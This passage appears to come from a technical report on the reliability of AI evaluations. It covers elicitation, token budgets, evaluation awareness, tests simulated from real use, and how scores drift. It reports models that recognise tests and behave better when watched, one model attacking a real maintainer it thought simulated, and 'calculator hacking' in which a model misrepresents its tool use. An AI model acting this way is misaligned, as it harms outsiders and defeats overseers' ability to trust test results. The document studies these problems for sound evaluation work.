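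Once evaluators have a count, they can work out how much the behaviour might have changed the score. Suppose the model solved 120 of the 400 runs, and 55 of the failures involved a refusal. Its true rate is 30 per cent if it would have failed those 55 runs anyway, and 44 per cent (175 of 400) if it would have solved them all. A developer whose threshold lies between the two cannot tell which side the model is on, and needs to run those tasks again with a version that does not refuse. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking first whether a behaviour occurs mainly in successes or failures. If nearly all the cheating happened in failed runs, it cannot have inflated the score by much.

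One objection is that the language model reading the transcripts also makes mistakes, so this replaces one unreliable measurement with another. Kirgis and colleagues answer that finding a specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than completing a task of thousands of steps. They also want people to check the results on a sample that was not used to write the language model's instructions. As with any other grader, this check would provide the sensitivity and specificity needed to correct the count. It would not help with cheating that leaves no trace in the transcript.

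Transcripts can also be misread. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded games and the reasoning behind them to study how the two models scored below 0.5%. That review inspired OpenAI to look at GPT-5.6 Sol's games, and at first OpenAI too thought the model did not seem very bright. On a closer look, it noticed that the harness was deleting the model's reasoning after every move. To find such a fault, a reviewer has to compare what the model wrote at each step with what it could still see at the next.

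## When the test does not bring out what the model would do

The harness that discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning made the model look much weaker at puzzle games than it was. A safety evaluation can also make a model look safer than it is, even when the software works. The evaluators may fail to bring out an ability that a determined user would find, or the model may recognise the test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

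### Bringing out an ability

Suppose the developer of the biological test asked each of its 200 questions once, with plain instructions and no tools. An attacker might do much more. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the main techniques for bringing out what a model can do. Evaluators can reword the prompt, for example to make the model plan before it answers. They can give it tools such as a command line, and software that lets it check and revise its work. They can fine-tune it by training it further on examples from the relevant field. They can get past its safeguards or test a version without them.

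AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds the technique of generating several answers and choosing the best. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times would have. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation may therefore in effect be testing a much less advanced model than the one attackers will use.

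How hard a developer should try to bring out a model's capabilities depends on the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing budget. For a threat model about novices, AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between real novices and a model. But a novice can download software written by someone more skilled, so the developer should not assume that unskilled users will have only simple tools. The developer should also test the model with its safeguards off, especially if attackers might obtain the model itself.

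### Success against budget

The simplest way to get more out of a model is to let it work for longer. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) that a model reads and writes during an attempt. Until late 2025 the limit made little difference in cyber tests, because models lost track of what they had done and stopped making progress. AISI reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) that it raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt and had the software summarise earlier work so that the model could keep going. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

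An attacker could easily afford this. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, converts the success rates into time horizons at 80% success, whereas METR's measure uses 50%. For the leading models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI said in May 2026 that the longest task in its suite was 12 hours. The evidence that more tokens lengthen the horizon is stronger. Across cyber and software tasks, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would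 take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The effect is not universal. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets on five benchmarks outside cyber security. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

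| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
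| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues say TerminalBench has little left to gain, but they had raised its token limit by only about a third. Its scores were rising almost as fast as those on FrontierMath, for which they used only 12 problems. Scores on HealthBench do seem to have levelled off. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

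In the biological test, a large budget with credit for any right answer could overstate how much the model helps a novice, because a novice with ten different explanations for a dead cell culture may have no way of telling which is correct. In the cyber evaluations, the software told the model whether it had succeeded, which is fairly realistic because a hacker can usually see whether an attack worked. McFadyen and colleagues ran the models on Humanity's Last Exam both with and without such feedback, and the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with it and 8.3 without. Even without feedback, a model got credit if any of its submissions was right, and counting only its first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks.

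### Reporting and extending the curve

Because the score depends on the budget, a developer should report it at several budgets. The resulting curve shows whether the test stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply a curve is still rising at the limit, in points per tenfold increase:

g = [score at the limit − score at half the limit]/log₁₀ 2

They treat a curve as nearly flat if g is below 1. By this rule, all ten models they examined on AISI's cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. But with 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two extra successes in the second half of the budget give a g of 1.9, so a curve can count as rising on very little evidence. The developer should therefore report both g and its uncertainty.

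Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of a developer's cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens, 26 per cent with 5 million and 32 per cent with 10 million, and the developer's limit for release is 50 per cent. Each doubling adds 6 points, so g is about 20 and the score of 32 is only a lower bound. If the pattern continues, the success rate at budget B, in millions of tokens, is

s(B) = 32 + 6 × log₂(B/10)

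and it reaches 50 per cent at 80 million tokens. If the three rates come from separate runs and each has a standard error of 2 points, the forecast for 80 million has a standard error of 5.8 and a 95 per cent interval of 39 to 61 per cent. A developer that relies on the forecast cannot say on which side of its limit the model would fall.

That interval is also valid only if the line stays straight. The line must bend eventually, because no model can solve more than all the tasks, and it may bend early if the remaining tasks need a skill the model lacks. On The Last Ones, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, while the newer Mythos Preview levelled off at a high one. The line could also bend because the harness handles very long attempts badly. An attacker with a better harness would then do better than the forecast. A developer also can't reuse an earlier model's slope,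 because newer models generally gain more from extra tokens. AISI is working on forecasts from cheaper runs but still lists the problem as open.

Irregular, a company that ran its own cyber tests alongside AISI's, proposes choosing the token budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On hard tasks, as the budget grows, this cost should fall when the first successes appear, then rise when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. AISI suggests setting the budget where the cost per success is lowest, to avoid overspending. That makes sense for estimating what an attack would typically cost, but an attacker who needs only one success against a valuable target may be willing to spend more.

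### Tuning on the questions that count

Elicitation can also produce a score that is too high. Suppose the developer tries 20 prompts on all 200 biology questions and reports the best result. If the prompts are equally good and the model's success rates on individual questions are evenly spread, each score has a standard error of 2.9 points from chance variation between runs. The best of the 20 scores will be about 5 points too high on average, so a model with a true score of 52 per cent will be reported at about 57.

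In tests for dangerous capabilities, this error is on the cautious side. It becomes dangerous when a developer adjusts its safeguards against a list of attacks and then reports how well they resist the same list, because the safeguards will look stronger than they are.

To prevent this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators use an exploratory set of two to five questions to see how the model responds. They try out prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the questions. The remaining 20 to 30 per cent are the evaluation set, which they do not look at until they have fixed every setting. The network also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and rejected.

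With 200 questions, this might mean 5 for exploration, 145 for tuning and 50 for the reported score. Scoring on 50 questions instead of 200 raises the standard error of a score near 52 per cent from 3.5 points to 7.1 and widens the 95 per cent interval to 38–66. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of a set usually matters more. A developer whose tuning needs only 50 questions should keep the other 145 for the final score.

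The developer must also keep related questions in the same set. If it wrote five questions about each of 40 failed experiments and divided the questions at random, most experiments would appear in both the tuning set and the evaluation set. A prompt tuned on four questions about an experiment may well help the model answer the fifth.

### Models that recognise a test

Better elicitation does little about a model that behaves differently because it recognises the test. This evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for propensity tests, but a model might also deliberately underperform on capability tests. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic accepts this possibility in its 2026 Risk Report.

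A model's suspicion that it is in a test can distort a propensity test in either direction. The model may behave better than usual if it thinks its conduct is being examined, or worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it expects no real harm. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer whom it described in its reasoning as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated situations of the same kind (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the later Anthropic models Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in 1 per cent or less.

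Both distortions may be present in these figures. In 89 per cent of runs, Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. The later Anthropic models suspected that their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, meaning a stronger tendency to act as people intend.

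### Estimating awareness

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so evaluators can count how often it mentions a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites two such counts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs testing for scheming, the covert pursuit of its own aims. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report published with that model, Anthropic reports that such mentions rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

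Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, since it may recognise one without mentioning it. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 per cent of runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45 per cent of its answers.

Asking directly has the opposite weakness, because the question can prompt the model to consider whether it is being tested. It measures whether a model can recognize a test, not whether it was already thinking about one. Li and colleagues gave 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each. They mainly report the AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly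 chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each company's family did best.

These figures depend on the questions and the transcripts. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model could work poorly for another, lowering the AUROC by up to 0.08. They also found that every model they compared rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. An evaluator that mixes transcripts from several companies may therefore be measuring whether a model recognises a writing style.

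A third method compares realistic and artificial versions of the same task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) recreates real coding tasks from AISI's staff in the evaluation software. If a model suspects a test more often in the recreated version, the artificial surroundings are the cause. If it suspects a test equally often in both versions, the task itself looks like a test, and the model would presumably be just as suspicious in real use. The comparison cannot easily cover the situations that matter most, because AISI's staff do not give their coding assistants real opportunities to cause a disaster.

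Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether it is processing a test. Li and colleagues cite studies that found such a signal in several openly available models, and others in which strengthening or suppressing the signal changed safety-related behaviour. The second kind of study is stronger evidence, because a probe alone might detect only exam-like formatting. But changing internal activity can have side effects, so a change in behaviour may not be due to awareness alone. Most outside evaluators also lack this access.

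To see how much awareness could matter, let a be the share of tests a model recognises, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in conversations it takes for tests, and r₀ its rate in those it takes to be real. The evaluator then measures

r_test = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Suppose the rate is 1 per cent in tests the model does not recognise (r₀) and zero in tests it does (r₁). If the model recognises 2 per cent of tests, the measured rate is 0.98 per cent and the error hardly matters. If it recognises 45 per cent, the measured rate is 0.55 per cent, and if it recognises 99 per cent, the measured rate is 0.01 per cent. Evaluators could estimate r₀ and r₁ by separating the runs in which the model mentions a test from those in which it does not, but some runs would land in the wrong group because the model recognised the test without saying so. The runs in which it mentions a test may also be the ones with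 the most blatant temptations, in which case the two rates would differ even if awareness had no effect.

### Tests built from real use

Evaluators can make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. According to Kumari, Anthropic's recent system cards describe scenarios based on real internal transcripts and supported by realistic infrastructure. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) mentions an earlier study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges towards misbehaviour cut measured sabotage almost to zero. The artificial tests may have exaggerated the danger, but the finding combines two changes, and the reduction in nudges might account for most of the effect.

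OpenAI has gone further and built tests from its users' conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an existing model from users who had given permission, and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. To forecast the new model's behaviour, they used an automatic grader to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, they checked their forecasts by running the same grader on real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

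These simulated conversations were much harder to recognise as tests than conventional evaluations were. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the transcripts from each kind of conventional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, and the same was true on two other measures based on the model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 distinguished conventional evaluations from real conversations far better than the models in Li and colleagues' study did, probably because many of the evaluations had obvious features such as exam-style questions.

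When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. On the subset that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the existing tests. Those tests use real prompts selected because they had caused problems before.

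Predicting the actual rate was harder. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast would correlate well because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues had committed in advance to a more demanding comparison, against a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but was no better overall (p = 0.66). It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, and these matter more for a release decision.

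The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. If the limit for release had been 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed based on the forecast even though its real rate was over the limit. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and say they have since fixed the likely cause. They calculate that without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

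The method is harder to apply to agents, whose actions depend on files and services that change as they work. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the results of the agent's tools. A third model then tried to tell the real runs from the imitations. At first, it mistook the imitation for the real run only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, after the imitator received the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool results and read-only access to some services. A more capable model might still notice the difference.

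Tests based on real conversations are also unlikely to reveal rare catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10 per cent chance of including it (1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095). Past conversations may also lack the requests that people will make once a model can do something new. Tests based on ordinary use therefore cannot replace tests that deliberately put a model in dangerous situations, even though the model can most easily recognise those as tests.

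### How much a pass is still worth

Evaluators disagree about how serious the problem has become. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching. According to Kumari, Anthropic also accepts in its Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

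Others interviewed by NPR think the results remain valuable. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research organisation, considers them some of the industry's best evidence about safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, doubts that results reveal much beyond the settings tested, but he sees fairly strong evidence that current models are not pursuing some long-term goal when they cheat on tasks.

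Both views can be right, because a model's awareness of being tested weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. Suppose a developer initially sees a 20 per cent chance that its model is badly behaved. A well-behaved model passes the test 99 per cent of the time, and a badly behaved model that does not recognise the test passes 20 per cent of the time. A pass then lowers the developer's estimate to about 5 per cent, and a failure raises it to about 95. Now suppose a badly behaved model recognises the test 80 per cent of the time and always behaves well when it does, so it passes 84 per cent of the time overall. Starting from the same 20 per cent, a pass lowers the estimate only to 17.5 per cent, but a failure still raises it to 80.

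Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a failure as important evidence even if the model thought its surroundings were simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated, and some models claim to be in a simulation even during real use.

Passing the test is then weaker evidence, so developers also need evidence that does not depend on fooling the model. Anthropic plans to rely partly on monitoring models in use. Monitoring the public version comes too late to inform the release decision, but a company can use a model internally or give it to a small group, and watch what it does before releasing it more widely.

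## How scores drift and how drift is detected

Suppose the developer runs its biological test on every new model, and this year's model scores 52 per cent, as last year's did. The developer can conclude that the danger has not grown only if 52 per cent still means what it did a year ago. The test itself may have drifted. The score can also change in meaning because the company hosting the model has altered it, because novices have better tools, or because the threshold now corresponds to a different level of ability.

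### What can change while the name stays the same

Outside evaluators usually test a model on a server run by someone else, who can change the model or its settings without telling them. The best evidence on how often this happens is *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which queried 189 models hosted by 10 companies every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the models gave to possible next words. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 models. When some of the companies were asked to confirm, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose hosted versions users might expect to stay the same.

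A change in server setup can change a model's score substantially. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing company, ran the official weights of three open models on its own machines and compared the scores with those from commercial hosts. On a test of tool use, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 per cent, while the reference copy scored 37. On a set of expert questions, the hosts of GLM-5.2 with the tightest limits on answer length scored half the reference or less. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. These differences are between hosts, but a single host that switched setups would show the same change over time. Simon Willison, who writes about language models, noticed in an earlier comparison that most of the best-scoring hosts seemed to run the latest version of the same serving software, so a routine update may be enough to change a score.

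Ordinary monitoring tends to miss such changes because the altered model still answers every request without returning an error. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies measurement failures that raise no alarm, estimates that people take between a day and several weeks to notice them. The International Network tells evaluators to check for a degraded server by comparing published scores with results on their exploratory set, which has only two to five questions. If a host cut a model's true score from 37 to 22 per cent, the expected number of right answers out of five would fall from 1.9 to 1.1, a drop too small to notice.

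The comparison group can change too. Many thresholds concern how much a model adds to what a novice could already do. Suppose a policy forbids releasing a model that doubles a novice's chance of success compared with the best tools already available, including earlier models. If each release multiplies the chance by 1.2, no release breaks the rule, yet the chance doubles after four releases (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this by comparing with the tools of 2021. That baseline is fixed, but it gets harder to measure because today's search engines include AI-written answers.

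Changing a test's questions can make a fixed threshold easier or harder to reach. Suppose the developer drops 50 of its 200 questions because nearly every model now gets them right. The model had answered 48 of those correctly, so its score falls to 56 out of 150, or 37 per cent. Against the experts' old score of 60 per cent, it now looks 23 points short of the danger level. But if the experts had answered 45 of the dropped questions correctly, their score also falls, from 120 out of 200 to 75 out of 150, or 50 per cent, and the real gap is 13 points.

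### A change of grader

Evaluators replace graders often, and a better grader can make an unchanged model look safer. In the earlier example, 1.15 per cent of responses were truly harmful, and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flagged 4.0 per cent. If the developer switches to a grader with the same sensitivity and a specificity of 0.98, the share flagged becomes

0.90 × 1.15% + 0.02 × 98.85% ≈ 3.0%

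The reported rate has dropped by a quarter although the model has not changed. If the limit for release were 3.5 per cent, the same model would fail with the old grader and pass with the new one. The switch can also hide a real deterioration. With the new grader, a successor whose true rate is 2.3 per cent would again score 4.0 per cent, so the developer would see no change even though the true rate had doubled. The correction formula for grader error removes the problem, provided the developer has measured the new grader's sensitivity and specificity.

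If the developer has kept the old responses, it can easily measure the effect of the switch by running both graders on them. Suppose that out of 2,000 stored responses, 24 are flagged only by the old grader and 4 only by the new one. The drop of 1.0 percentage point then has a standard error of 0.26 points, compared with 0.58 if each grader had marked a separate sample. People need to read only those 28 responses to find out which grader is right where the two differ, but this won't reveal mistakes that both graders make.

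In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three graders in its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of general ability into one score. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, so no single correction would have been right for every model. The company also updated the tasks and grading of a customer-service test in the same release, and the published figures do not separate the effect of that update from the effect of the new graders.

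### Watching a model that does not change

To detect drift, the developer needs to keep measuring something that should stay the same. It can store a reference model on its own machines and run the test on it weekly with identical questions and settings, so that only run-to-run variation remains. If the model answers each of 200 questions eight times, and its success rates on those questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of its score between runs is about 1 percentage point.

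Suppose the first 20 runs average 40 per cent (μ) with a standard deviation of 1 point (σ). The developer plots each later run on a control chart with limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, here at 37 and 43 per cent. If nothing changes and the errors follow a normal distribution, only about one run in 370 falls outside these limits, so the developer should investigate any run that does. The standard deviation should come from the runs themselves, because server faults and other weekly disturbances add variation that the theoretical figure leaves out.

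Control limits work well for sudden, large changes. After a 3-point drop, each run has an even chance of falling outside. After a 1-point drop, the chance is only 2.3 per cent per run, and the developer would wait 44 weeks on average for an alarm. A cumulative sum is faster for small changes because it adds up deviations that are individually unremarkable:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (x_t − μ)/σ − k)

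Here x_t is the reading in week t. The allowance k is usually half the shift the developer wants to catch, measured in standard deviations, and it pulls the sum back to zero while readings are normal. The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds h. This version catches rises. To catch falls, which are the more dangerous error in a capability test, the developer keeps a second sum with (μ − x_t) in place of (x_t − μ). With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the second sum might develop like this:

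| Week | Score (%) | Points below 40, minus 0.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 39.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 39.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 38.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 39.4 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 38.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 38.9 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 38.4 | 1.1 | 5.2 |

Every score is well inside the control limits, but the sum passes 5 in week 9. The sum was last at zero in week 2, which suggests the change began around week 3, so the developer can look up what it updated then. With these settings, a 1-point shift takes about 10 runs to detect on average instead of 44. The two sums together raise a false alarm about once in 465 runs.

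Detecting gradual drift requires a fixed baseline. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compared its results with a running mean and standard deviation over 100 samples. This method suits sudden changes, but 100 hourly samples cover only about four days, so the baseline would shift along with a change spread over several months.

An alarm does not identify the cause. The developer can narrow it down by repeating the measurement with different parts held fixed:

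| What the developer re-runs | What could have moved the result |
|---|---|
| Stored answers with known marks | Grader |
| Reference model on its own machines | Grader, tasks or harness |
| The same model at an outside host | Grader, tasks, harness or host |

If the stored answers get the same marks as before but the reference model's score has fallen, the fault is in the tasks or the harness. For example, a website used in a task may have changed, as happened with OSWorld.

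### Running two versions side by side

When evaluators change a test deliberately, they can measure the effect by running the old and new versions on the same models. METR did this when it revised its time horizon measure. The measure is not itself a release gate, but its revision is unusually well documented. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR simultaneously expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect.

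Claude Opus 4.5 went from 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) to 320 minutes. Because METR also ran the old tasks on the new software, the two changes can be separated for this model, and for three others METR tried every combination. The table gives time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
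| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not given | 320 |

For Opus 4.5, the new software lowered the time-horizon estimate by 19 minutes and the new tasks raised it by 50. Both figures include chance variation between runs. METR compared success rates task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old tasks with Vivaria, the old software. On the new tasks, the software made very little difference.

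METR notes that the new estimates mostly lie within the old confidence intervals, but this is a weak check for drift, as METR partly acknowledges. The old interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes because it allowed for an entirely different choice of tasks, although the two versions share many tasks. Almost any revision would have stayed inside an interval that wide. The task-by-task comparison is far more sensitive.

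The revision also shows that evaluators need more than one reference model, and that these must cover the whole range of ability, to detect this kind of change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon rose by only 7 per cent, from 56 to 60 minutes in the main results, so an evaluator using that model alone would have concluded that the two versions were interchangeable. But GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, and that of the November 2023 GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 34 times that GPT-4 model's on the first version and 89 times on the second. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and accepts that the quantity it measures has changed a little.

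### Linking versions through shared tasks

If some tasks appear in both versions, item response theory can put the results on one scale. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and models the chance that model i completes task j as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the ability at which the chance of success is one half, and a_j is how sharply the chance rises with ability. With a_j = 1, a model of ability 0.5 has a 62 per cent chance on a task of difficulty 0 and a 38 per cent chance on a task of difficulty 1. The percentages differ, but the ability is the same, so θ can be compared across versions where raw scores cannot.

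The scale has no natural zero, however. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities as they were, and so does stretching the scale if the a_j shrink to match. An evaluator who analyses two versions separately therefore gets two different scales. The shared tasks link them:

A = SD(b_new)/SD(b_old)

B = mean(b_new) − A × mean(b_old)

θ_new = A × θ_old + B

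The means and standard deviations are those of the shared tasks' difficulties on each scale. Suppose 40 shared tasks have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one, with the same standard deviation on both. Then A is 1 and B is −0.5, so a model with an ability of 1.0 on the old scale has an ability of 0.5 on the new one. The threshold has to be converted too. If experts had an ability of 1.2 on the old scale, they have 0.7 on the new one.

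If the differences between the two estimates of each task's difficulty have a standard deviation of 0.6, B has a standard error of about 0.1 with 40 shared tasks and 0.27 with five. That covers only chance error, and the method also makes several assumptions:

- One ability explains success on all the tasks. A model that is strong in virology and weak in chemistry breaks this assumption if the new version contains more chemistry.
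- Once ability is taken into account, success on one task says nothing about success on another. Five questions about the same failed experiment break it.
- The curve has the right shape, and the evaluator has tested enough models to estimate it.
- The shared tasks are as hard as they were before.

The last assumption is the most likely to fail, because tasks leak into training data. If newer models have seen the shared tasks in training, those tasks look easier than they are, and the link overstates the newer models' ability. An evaluator can catch a single leaked task because its difficulty has changed much more than the others'. If all the shared tasks leaked, their difficulties would change together, and comparing the tasks with one another would not reveal the leak.

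METR's time horizon uses a similar curve, but it bases the difficulty of a task on the time a skilled person needs. This puts both versions on the scale of human working time, so METR doesn't have to estimate A and B, but the link depends on the accuracy of the human times. In the new version, METR had timed people on 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. In principle, METR could also link the versions through the 102 tasks that stayed the same after it removed 15 of the original 170 and updated 53.

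### A correction with no new data

In March 2026 METR changed its results again without running new tests. The procedure that fits its curve of success against task length had included a penalty on steep curves, a technique called regularization, and METR decided this was a mistake. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow. This inflated the time horizons of strong models, whose curves then crossed 50 per cent at longer task lengths, and reduced those of weak models.

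Removing the penalty cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less. If Opus 4.5 had received the full cut, its time horizon would have fallen from 320 minutes to 256, below the original 289. A release rule with a five-hour limit would then have put the same model below the limit, then above it, then below it again. METR could recompute the whole series because it had kept the results of individual runs; final scores alone would not have been enough.

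In the same analysis, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the added successes, because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit failures on easy tasks. By the same logic, a server fault that made a strong model fail a few easy tasks could raise its reported time horizon, so degraded serving may not always lower a score.

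### An index that keeps changing

The Artificial Analysis index shows how quickly a published scale can change, although it is not a release gate. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 in August 2026 and 51 on version 4.3 the following month. The 12-point fall is not evidence that Opus 5 got worse, because between those versions Artificial Analysis added two demanding tests, removed one that the leading models had saturated, replaced two others with different or harder tests, and corrected some answer keys.

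Comparisons within one version are still fair because the company publishes every model's score on the current version, but the gaps between models also depend on the version. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.2. On version 4.3, Astra led by 6 points, with 53 to Sol's 47. One of the new tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has a tenth of the weight, and Astra beat Sol on it by 19.2 points, so it contributes 1.9 points of the lead. If a developer had defined "much more capable than the last model" as a 5-point gain, Astra would have met that definition on version 4.3 but not on version 4.2 in the same month.

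Some of the index's component scores are Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons. Only the differences between Elo ratings have meaning, so the scale needs one fixed point. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records that in June 2026 the company set human expert performance at 1,000 on GDPval-AA, a test of office work. By the end of September, the fixed point was instead one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, set at 1,600. A rating of 1,000 still means expert level only if the company chose 1,600 to preserve the old scale, so anyone who had written "below 1,000" into a release rule in June would have needed to check whether it did.

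### When the reference model disappears

When companies retire hosted models, evaluators can no longer use them as reference points or graders. METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models on its first version, partly because some were no longer available. It ran the new tasks on o1-preview and an early GPT-4 with the old software before those two models became unavailable. According to its methodology, Artificial Analysis had to replace two Google models it used as graders after Google withdrew them. For one test in which a language model plays the customer, Artificial Analysis chose an open-weight model so that the same version would stay available.

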